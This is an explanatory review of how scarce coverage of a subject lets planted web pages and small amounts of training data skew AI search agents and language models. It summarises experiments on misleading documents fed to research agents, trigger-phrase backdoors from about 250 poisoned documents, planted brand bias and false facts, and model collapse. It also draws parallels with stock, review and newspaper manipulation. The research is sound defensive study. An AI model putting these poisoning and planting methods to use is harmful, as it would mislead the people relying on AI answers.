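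Scarcity may matter more in the first of those two stages than in the second. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) skipped the first stage by inserting misleading documents directly into the material that research agents could retrieve. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote a false conclusion and generated credible-looking documents that supported it. None of the agents' reports adopted the false conclusion when no such document was inserted, but 54.7% did on average when one was.

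The agents also had genuine search results to read, but these didn't help them much. They adopted the misleading document's conclusion about as often when it was at the bottom of the results (64.5%) as when it was at the top (66.2%), and adding more misleading documents had no consistent effect. Agents may believe a misleading page in their search results even when other pages cover the subject.

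The researchers kept a document only if five models with web access all classified it as misleading. Three of those models also ran most of the agents in the experiment. They could identify a false document when asked to check it, but still relied on it when asked to write a report. The documents were also better disguised than most spam because, by default, they used an academic style and named a prestigious institution.

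On the opinion topic in the study by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the planted details rarely appeared in answers, even when a tool had cited the articles. The two findings may be compatible, because a made-up scientific result can be the most specific thing an agent reads on a question, whereas a planted opinion is one among many. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between subjects. Agents that had received the altered text recommended a fictitious roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, and a fictitious cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%.

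### Voids or grooming?

A politically charged dispute about subjects with few pages concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It accused the network of "grooming" language models, which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that AI systems will absorb them.

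*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots the following month and found much lower figures. Each chatbot was asked 13 questions, four times from each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 described the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third of the answers that didn't endorse the claim presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

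All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Five of those questions closely matched stories on Pravda sites that no mainstream outlet had debunked. Three of the 13 questions were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they had little else to cite.

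They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it. If the questions were obscure, the data-void explanation would predict roughly the higher figure, but that figure would describe chatbots' answers about little-known rumours that few people ask about.

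The researchers' data support the explanation better for citations than for false answers. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site, while Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other false answers could have come from the models' training, other websites or invention, and counting links can't show which. The researchers think invention is unlikely, partly because several chatbots gave the same false answers to the same questions.

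People who worry about grooming accept much of this. Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, argues that the study doesn't contradict the trend NewsGuard identified, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that chatbots pick up some stories because they have spread through so many fringe outlets, and that there are also deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation into chatbots that cite Russian state media, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids.

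Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network doesn't appear to be targeting anything. It translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories. They concede that they can't rule out such a campaign.

Bulk publishers, such as a spammer who makes a page for every phrase or a network that translates everything, don't have to know in advance which subjects lack competition. Most of their articles will lose to better sources, but a few will be the only page on their subject. Even if someone intended to influence chatbots, the influence may have worked only where there was a void. The choice between intent and the void as explanations matters mainly for deciding what to do. If the void is the problem, a short article about the Armenian laboratories from a reliable outlet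 would help, whatever the network's motives.

These findings come from 13 questions in English, put to chatbots on a single day in April 2025, and the chatbots' developers have since replaced the models. The study covered only what the chatbots retrieved and wrote, so it can't show whether the network's articles had entered their training data.

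## How can a few pages shape what an AI model learns?

Deleting a planted page should eventually remove it from AI search results, but a page that has already entered a model's training data can influence answers until the developer trains a replacement. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Shorter training afterward, called fine-tuning, turns the model into an assistant. Data poisoning means placing content in either kind of training data to change what the model does or says.

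### Why rare facts are fragile

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when its pretraining data contained about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000.

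People who had the relevant background text in front of them did best on the obscure questions, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did about as badly as the first on questions that originally had few, since there were few documents to remove.

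Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions, which now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they had it continue the article's text from just before the relevant name or date. They used ordinary questions to check whether it could recall the fact.

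Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. But when it answered without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages and only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. Letting it reason first narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Any subject with a Wikipedia article is already fairly prominent, so these results may be too optimistic for subjects without one.

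Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how far a larger model can make up for thin coverage. They had 38 models list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from ones with millions of scholarly works to ones with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. The quality of the lists roughly followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ)

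where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and coverage together explained 60% of the variation among 16 of the models. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in scholarly works added about 0.08 to the quality score, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.22 in one family of models. At those rates, a model has to be about 12 times as large to do as well on a topic with a thousandth of the literature.

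A model that knows little about a subject may say less about it without being less accurate. According to *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about the least popular people and things in a sample from the database Wikidata, and 39% for the most popular. Roughly three quarters of what it stated was correct in both cases.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested AI models on facts for which sources report two different answers. For people, organizations and events, the models gave both answers 38.7% of the time on average. For consumer products and services, they gave both 6.2% of the time and just one 62.1% of the time. A shopper who asks about a small product will therefore seldom learn when its seller and its critics disagree.

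### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few bad pages can change a model's behavior even when they are a tiny share of its training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into each collection of text. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

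A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

This result is easy to over-interpret, because a model that produces gibberish on cue hasn't acquired a false belief. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect would survive the fine-tuning that every commercial chatbot goes through. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

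### What the planted text has to outweigh

Kandpal and colleagues found that the amount of relevant text matters a great deal, while Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean text hardly matters. These results are compatible because most clean text isn't relevant. A trigger phrase is an extremely thin niche. Almost nobody but the attacker uses it, so the planted documents make up nearly all the text that contains it, however large the collection is.

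Suppose a collection has g genuine documents on a subject and somebody adds b bad ones. The bad share is

b/(g + b)

The total size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula. For 250 bad documents, the share depends on the genuine coverage as follows:

| Genuine documents on the subject | Share of bad documents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 2,000 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

A larger set of training data protects a subject from manipulation only if it includes more genuine text about that subject. Collecting ten times as many web pages would add a lot of text about vitamin D but perhaps none about beekeeping software.

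The relevant g may also be smaller than the total number of pages on a topic. If 2,000 pages discuss a drug but only 100 mention whether it is safe with alcohol, 250 pages making a false claim about alcohol would be 71% of the pages on that question. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a study in Nature Medicine, lists how often medical terms occur in a widely used training collection. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest.

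The share can't be the only thing that matters, since 100 documents failed even though their share was also about 100%. A model apparently needs some minimum number of examples to learn an association. That minimum is a manipulator's main obstacle in a thin niche, while on a crowded subject the main obstacle is the genuine text. This is an inference from separate experiments. Planting the same 250 documents on subjects with different amounts of genuine coverage would test it directly.

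*Nightshade* (2023) makes a similar argument about image generators. Only 0.1% of one generator's training images are associated with "dog" and 0.04% with "fantasy", so an attacker targeting either concept has to offset a tiny part of the training images. But an attacker targeting "dog" also has to offset images of related things, such as puppies and wolves. In text, general medical writing may give an obscure drug some similar protection.

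Adding ordinary text doesn't always weaken the effect of planted text, at least in fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes training a small model to answer in German when a prompt involved the name Michael. With 2,500 planted examples among 97,500 ordinary ones, the model did so 92% of the time in a single run. Without any ordinary examples, it needed about 50,000 planted ones. But when there were few planted examples, a very large amount of ordinary text weakened the effect.

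A lie repeated across pages may also be easier to learn than a collection of honest mistakes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) measured how strongly small models favoured correct answers over wrong ones that were equally common in their mathematical training text. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to correct answers, while models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. The paper argues that random errors are hard to predict from the problem, whereas a coherent set of false answers would not be. People who make mistakes about beekeeping software presumably make different ones, but a spammer's pages will all make the same claim.

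### From gibberish to false facts

Later and parallel experiments tested claims and preferences instead of gibberish. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often the model considered a sentence favouring the promoted company more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score 50%. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored as follows, averaged over three pairs of companies:

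| Planted share of the text | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning on general chat and safety examples removed most of the bias. The smallest model kept about 40% of its bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, fine-tuning would leave little bias in a commercial model, but a model with 1.3 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

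Citroën and Renault are famous, but probably few pages state outright that one is better than the other. The comparison may therefore be thin, so this example may not show that crowded subjects are just as vulnerable. The same was true of asking chatbots for the ten best brands of baijiu.

The amount of text about a brand may also affect how popular a model rates it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used an open model whose training text is public. The model's judgments of which names are better known matched how often the names appeared in that text more closely than their popularity on Wikipedia. Frequency in the training data works a bit like a ranking signal, and anyone who publishes a lot can add to it.

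The best-known test of false medical claims replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took 2,000 AI-generated articles, which cost $5 to make, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. That is a modest effect on a subject with a great deal of genuine text, but it is still worrying given how little the articles cost.

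Implanting a particular false belief takes more documents than making a model produce gibberish. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that fine-tuned models typically began to treat a false fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, and that wildly implausible facts needed more. At about 500 tokens per document, that is 1 to 5 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. These figures come from different models and methods, but none is a large amount of text. A spammer who makes a page for every phrase could easily produce more.

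Concentrated training can change a model's answers even about very familiar facts. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. Afterward, the false capital beat the true one in 96–100% of direct comparisons. The models had surely encountered Paris far more than 1,000 times, but not in this latest round of training, so a claim's share of the most recent text seems to matter as well as its share overall.

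The false answers had much less effect on decisions. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and a fixed rule then picks a city from its answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. But some models that still favoured the true capital when asked directly gave answers in the game that led to the false one, so checking a model with simple factual questions can miss damage.

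They also trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales, but police said 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of 36 answers to general questions about the fires included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. The models often didn't reproduce the number 183 but still repeated the story. These posts made up 1.76% of the training text, about 11,000 times the share in the largest of Souly and colleagues' models, so the result shows the effect of concentrated exposure, not of a few stray posts.

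Evidence on whether such effects survive later training is mixed. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that planted biases in factual and product comparisons lasted through the training that turns a model into a well-behaved assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted behaviour almost disappeared when 0.01% or 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, with the trigger working on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.0005% is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the total in the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. So 250 documents may be enough to affect a raw model but far too few to affect the product that people use, particularly if the planted behaviour is complicated.

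A model that remembers little about a rare subject is also easier to mislead when it answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that when a prompt contradicts a memorized answer, models are more likely to keep that answer if the subject is common in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues had recommended retrieval for rare facts, and giving models the right paragraph did remove the drop in accuracy on those facts. Retrieval helps less if somebody planted the paragraph, and on an obscure subject the model has little memorized information that could contradict it.

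### Whole languages as thin niches

A low-resource language, one with little digital text available for training, can have thin coverage of every subject at once. There too, a model is more likely to recall facts that appear more often in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied an open model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens and found a correlation of 0.93, across languages, between how often a fact appeared (on a logarithmic scale) and the model's chance of recalling it.

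Much of the text in these languages appears to be machine-translated. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) matched sentences on the web with their translations, collecting 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. The sentences that existed in the most languages had the worst translations, and the researchers took this low quality as a sign of machine translation. On an automatic measure of quality, translation pairs averaged 74.5 when a sentence existed in only two languages and 68.3 when it existed in eight or more.

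A translated sentence in one of the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. So most translated text in the smaller languages seems to come from mass machine translation. Thompson and colleagues conclude that it also makes up a large fraction of all web text in those languages, but this is less certain because they could calculate the translated share only for the 54 largest of the 90. The study also left out languages that translation software didn't support, which would have had less of this problem.

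The mass-translated text was worse in content as well as grammar. Professional linguists classed 22.5% of English sentences with one translation as "conversation and opinion", compared with 40.1% of those that existed in eight or more languages. When the researchers looked up a sample of the second group, most came from articles that took no expertise to write, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The researchers think the articles' owners wrote them in English for the advertising income and translated them to earn more. By the break-even rule, a nearly free translation is worth posting even if it earns only a few cents.

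The web pages in the study date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots. Translation software has improved a lot since then, so newer pages probably have fewer errors, but there are very likely more such pages.

Developers also need to know which language a page is in, but automatic language identification is unreliable for small languages. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) found mislabelled text when they manually audited web-crawled datasets for *Quality at a Glance*. A developer can therefore overestimate how much text in a language a model has seen.

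Filtering may make this worse. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, warns that software for removing synthetic text may discard authentic but unusual writing and keep synthetic text. Graf and colleagues suggest that low-resource languages may also be easier to saturate with deliberate poison. This follows from the share calculation, but they ran their experiments in English and didn't test it.

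### Has bad Wikipedia text made any model worse?

Developers treat Wikipedia as a high-quality source and typically repeat it several times in the training text, according to Thompson and colleagues. Even so, it is a tiny part of a large English collection. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in one open collection. In a small language, its share can be much larger. Suppose a developer finds 3,000 documents in a language, and 1,500 of them are Wikipedia articles. Including each article three times raises Wikipedia's share from 50% to 75%. If nobody fluent wrote those articles, as was the case with most of the old Greenlandic edition, the developer has included the worst text available three times.

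Software that filters web pages for quality often favours pages that resemble Wikipedia. This is sensible in English, but a machine-translated encyclopedia article is structured like a good source even if its grammar is poor.

It is harder to show that the bad Wikipedia articles harmed a model. A chatbot's poor Greenlandic doesn't prove it, because the scarcity of Greenlandic text would be enough to cause that. A developer would settle the question by training the same model with and without the bad articles and having fluent speakers judge the results without knowing which was which. Kandpal and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on trivia. Thompson, Kreutzer and their colleagues measured the text but didn't compare models trained with and without it.

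The result of such a test is hard to predict. Clumsy translations contain real vocabulary and mostly true facts, so a model trained without them might do worse at trivia and better at grammar. A small number of template articles like those in Cebuano could be harmless or even useful, but millions of near-identical sentences about beetles would teach a model a very narrow version of the language.

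### When models learn from models

Web text and AI models can form a feedback loop. A translation program trained on web text in a small language makes mistakes, people post its translations, and the next program is trained on those translations. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described the general problem, called model collapse. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data, and rare content tends to disappear first.

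*Future of AI Models* (2025) explains that synthetic text overrepresents whatever was already common and underrepresents the rest. Even a perfectly unbiased model would eventually lose rare subjects, because a finite sample can miss them altogether. If a fraction p of documents concerns a subject, the chance that a new collection of n documents contains none about it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 10,000 documents are drawn at random, a subject covered by one document in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of being missed entirely. For a subject covered by one in 1,000, the chance is less than one in 20,000. A model trained only on the drawn documents cannot bring a missing subject back. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) tested a formula for when subjects disappear in 31,054 training runs of a small neural network, and found that the timing of the first disappearance depended mainly on this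 randomness in sampling.

Counting documents won't necessarily reveal the loss. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) shows that a rare category can stay the same size or even grow while its characteristic examples vanish, because altered examples of common things drift into it. Similarly, a wiki could appear to grow as it gains thousands of machine-translated articles while its few fluent writers leave.

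The usual reply to concerns about model collapse comes from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024). Earlier experiments had replaced the real data with synthetic data in each generation. When the researchers kept the real data and added the synthetic data to it, collapse no longer occurred.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each generation produces n documents sampled from the latest model. If each batch replaces the previous one, the random errors in a subject's share add up, and after ten generations their variance is about ten times that of a single batch. If every batch stays in the collection, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the total when it arrives, and it adds only 1/i² as much variance. The total is then proportional to

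1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which is about 1.55 after ten batches and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

This is reassuring for the web as a whole, since nobody plans to throw away all the text that people have written, but it is less reassuring for thin niches. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers use "model collapse" to mean at least eight different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether a model's overall error grows without limit, but that error can stay low while the model does badly on rare subjects. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained on real data alone.

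The calculation also assumes that synthetic text is right on average. But translation software repeats the same kinds of mistakes, so its errors don't cancel out. If nine batches of machine translations are added to one batch of genuine text of the same size, the genuine text makes up only a tenth of the total.

Keeping the original data is only possible where some exists. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding new real data in each generation. New English text appears every day without anyone planning it, but new text in a language as small as Inari Saami depends on people like those who run its Wikipedia.

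## Are thin niches manipulated before crowded ones?

Winning an Amazon best-seller badge with three sales shows that a small ranking can be manipulated. Showing that small rankings are manipulated before large ones requires evidence about both, which only a few studies have. These studies cover stock markets, newspapers, restaurant reviews and product searches, and they seem to disagree. "First" can mean cheapest to capture, earliest to attract manipulators, or most completely taken over, and much of the disagreement disappears once these meanings are separated.

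### Cheapest to capture

Economists call a stock liquid if people can trade a lot of it without changing its price much. Yakov Amihud devised a common measure of illiquidity, which divides the size of a day's percentage price change by the dollar value of that day's trading and averages the result over many days. Suppose two stocks each move 2% on a typical day, one on $100,000 of trading and the other on $100 million. By this measure, $10,000 of buying goes with a move of 0.2% in the first stock and 0.0002% in the second. That makes the thinly traded stock a thousand times easier to push, though the measure is crude because prices also move on news.

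Obscurity also makes the push more convincing. When few analysts follow a company, other traders find it harder to tell whether an aggressive buyer knows something or is faking demand. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, estimated that a 20% drop in the number of analysts' forecasts raises the probability of manipulation by about 4%.

Search provides less direct evidence. An invented concept got into AI answers far more easily than an opinion people already discussed, but the topics also differed in other ways.

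### Where manipulators go

No study has established when manipulation began in small and large rankings of the same kind. The closest substitute is how often manipulation occurs in each.

*Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) found 142 manipulation cases in the litigation releases of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from January 1990 to October 2001. Of the 100 cases in which the market could be identified, 68 involved stocks on the OTC Bulletin Board or the Pink Sheets, where small companies traded under light regulation, and only three involved the New York Stock Exchange. The two lightly regulated markets listed thousands of companies, but far fewer than 22 times as many as the New York exchange, so they had more manipulation cases per listed company.

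The NASDAQ Small Cap Market is an exception in their table. It was also small and fairly illiquid, but it had only two cases. It listed fewer companies than the Bulletin Board, which accounts for some of the difference, but Aggarwal and Wu credit its disclosure and trading rules, which resembled those of NASDAQ's main market. Small companies on the Bulletin Board didn't have to file annual reports with regulators until June 2000.

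Comerton-Forde and Putniņš studied a narrower trick, trading heavily just before the market closes to change the day's final price. Investment funds' reported performance depends on closing prices, so a fund manager may want to raise them on the last day of a quarter. The researchers compared 184 prosecuted instances on four US and Canadian exchanges with about 1.25 million other stock-days (one stock on one day).

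The stocks in prosecuted cases were less liquid than other stocks, as the thin-niche theory predicts. But when the researchers corrected for undetected fraud and sorted stocks into five groups from most to least liquid, manipulation was most likely in the third and fourth groups. The least liquid stocks were less attractive targets because few people benefit from a false closing price in them. Fund managers hold few of these stocks, and the stocks seldom have options or belong to an index.

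These two studies are compatible because Comerton-Forde and Putniņš excluded over-the-counter markets. Even their thinnest stocks traded on an exchange, whereas most of the cases that Aggarwal and Wu could assign to a market came from thinner ones. The schemes also made money differently. Those in over-the-counter markets mostly involved inflating a stock to sell it to the public, which can work with almost any company, while raising a closing price is profitable only if some contract or bonus depends on it.

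### A richer prize at a higher price

Manipulators care about profit, so a larger reward can justify spending more. As an invented example, suppose that promoting a product takes $200 of setup work plus one fake review, at $10 each, for every genuine one. Suppose also that success brings in $25 per genuine review, since products with more reviews have more customers, and that sites watch popular products more closely.

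| Genuine reviews | Cost | Prize | Chance of collecting it | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $300 | $250 | 100% | −$50 |
| 100 | $1,200 | $2,500 | 90% | $1,050 |
| 1,000 | $10,200 | $25,000 | 60% | $4,800 |
| 10,000 | $100,200 | $250,000 | 30% | −$25,200 |

The smallest product is the cheapest to promote, but promoting it loses money. The product with 1,000 reviews is the best target, although promoting it costs 34 times as much. The largest product would be an even better target if nobody were watching it. Closing prices follow much the same pattern, which may help explain why most Amazon sellers who bought reviews were not in obscure categories.

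As with spam pages, automation makes the most difference to the smallest targets. If software cuts the set-up cost from $200 to $2, manipulating the product with 10 reviews goes from a $50 loss to a $148 profit, while the same $198 saving hardly changes the profit from the product with 1,000 reviews.

### Restaurants with more rivals

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, found that restaurants on Yelp became more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews when they faced more competition. As a stand-in for fake reviews, they used those that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total.

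This is a little surprising, because in a crowded market most customers who avoid the victim will go to a restaurant other than the attacker's. But a restaurant with more rivals has more potential attackers. If each rival has the same 2% chance of posting a fake bad review, a restaurant with three rivals has about a 6% chance of receiving at least one, and a restaurant with twenty has about a 33% chance.

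The same study also partly supports the opposite view. Restaurants were more likely to fake reviews when their reputation was weak, because they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which have less to gain from Yelp, cheated less. So crowded markets produced more attacks on rivals, while a thin record gave a restaurant more reason to fake reviews of itself. A niche can have few competitors but many reviews for each, or the reverse.

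Yelp's filter is an imperfect measure of fake reviews, since it may remove honest reviews by people who rarely post. Luca and Zervas also examined businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

### Most completely taken over

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) compared small and large newspapers in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, though they measured AI-generated text, not fraud. They ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of the articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. The figure was 9.3% for newspapers with a print circulation under 100,000 and 1.7% for larger ones.

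That is a ratio of more than five to one, but it is calculated across articles, so the papers that publish the most dominate it. When every newspaper counts equally, the averages are 8.5% for the smaller papers and 5.0% for the largest. The difference is still statistically significant, but only barely, because there are few very large papers. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019 and cover only about half the newspapers.

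Ownership seems to matter at least as much as size. The detector flagged over 15% of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% at papers owned by Hearst and Nash Holdings, the owner of the Washington Post. At Advance Publications, which has several widely read local sites, it flagged 81% of the weather reports. Advance discloses that it uses AI for those reports.

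The detector flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, against 8% of those in English. To test whether machine translation might have confused the detector, Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and tested them again. The translations scored lower on average, which suggests that translation alone doesn't explain the gap. Most of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish, a language with an enormous amount of text, so the shortage was presumably in the newsrooms rather than the language.

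None of this is strictly manipulation, since a newspaper that uses a chatbot to fill its own pages isn't trying to win a position it hasn't earned. It is better evidence of what a small staff fails to catch. The researchers checked 100 articles that the detector classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second.

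The most prestigious pages in the study went against the trend. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles over the same summer. Guest contributors such as politicians and executives accounted for most of the AI use, while veteran columnists hardly used AI. Guest slots in national newspapers are scarce and valuable, and outsiders compete for them. But most of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI text, so many of the guests may only have used AI to polish their own arguments. English Wikipedia is also busy and receives a lot of AI text, although its editors remove much of it.

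Product searches are a stronger case for the crowded side. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) searched Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" about every two weeks for a year. They looked for affiliate links, which pay a website a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something there.

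Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Google, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, but only 2.35% of a collection of 200 million popular web pages. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since most web pages aren't about shopping. A fairer baseline is a simple research search engine that matches words and ignores most of what commercial engines measure. Affiliate pages made up 18% of its results for the same queries, so Google's share was about 1.6 times as high and Bing's about 2.3 times.

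An affiliate link isn't proof of spam either, because careful reviewers also earn commissions. The researchers therefore classified the most common websites by hand. Of the 45 from Google's results, four were outright spam and seven were "review farms", which mass-produce shallow product lists. For DuckDuckGo, 19 of 62 were spam. Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links and simpler, more repetitive prose.

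Google told Fast Company that the study looked only "narrowly at product review content". That is a reasonable objection if the question is about Google as a whole, as it is in the study's title. But a narrow focus is close to what a comparison between subjects needs, because commissions come from product reviews.

Some of the queries were for less crowded niches, though, such as "best anvils" and "best alphabet toys". Bevendorff and colleagues reported the results for these together with those for headphones and the other products. Splitting their public data by search volume would show whether anvil buyers see more spam than headphone buyers.

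Crowded subjects do get more help from search engines. Over the year, Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking, three of which dealt specifically with product reviews. Spam sites often vanished after these updates, and affiliate pages then slowly regained ground until the next one. Search engines are unlikely to release an update for a niche as small as anvils.

### What gets counted

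Researchers run most of their experiments with planted false content in empty niches, because this takes few resources and hardly anyone will come across the result. Guerra and colleagues drafted 90 topics for their study of AI search and kept 56. To check that a topic was empty, they asked ChatGPT for everything relevant to it and generally kept the topic if little or nothing came back. They rejected the outdated medical term "hysteria" because too much authoritative material still used it. They also dropped claims about hidden vaccine side effects, to avoid adding to a real dispute. Their 31% success rate therefore applies to topics they had selected for having little or no competition.

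Counts of real fraud have a different problem, because they include only the fraud that somebody caught. Suppose investigators find 10 manipulated items per thousand in a crowded category and 5 per thousand in a thin one. If they catch half of the manipulation in the crowded category but only a tenth in the thin one, the thin category actually has more, with 50 manipulated items per thousand compared with 20. Small-language wikis and obscure shop categories are probably undercounted in this way, because fewer people check them.

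In stock markets the bias might run the other way. Aggarwal and Wu acknowledge that their cases may include only poor manipulators. They argue that this doesn't affect their tests of how prices behave, partly because trades are easier to hide in a busy stock. But if that is true, the SEC will have missed more manipulation in busy stocks, and the real split between markets is less lopsided than 68 to 3. The yearly totals also vary, from one case in 1994 to 30 in 2001, which may reflect the SEC's efforts as much as the amount of manipulation.

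Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tried to correct for uneven detection with a method called detection controlled estimation. In their hypothetical example, a population of 100 people is split evenly between high and low IQs. Each half contains ten manipulators, but regulators catch nine of those with low IQs and only one of those with high IQs. Someone who counted only convictions would conclude that people with low IQs are nine times as likely to manipulate, although both groups do so at the same rate.

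Now suppose that manipulators, unlike everyone else, are willing to take risks, and that each half has ten such people. In the well-policed half, nine of the ten risk-takers have convictions. Applying that 90% to the ten risk-takers in the other half gives an estimate of nine manipulators there, although regulators caught only one. The estimated total is 18, which is much closer to the true 20 than the ten convictions are.

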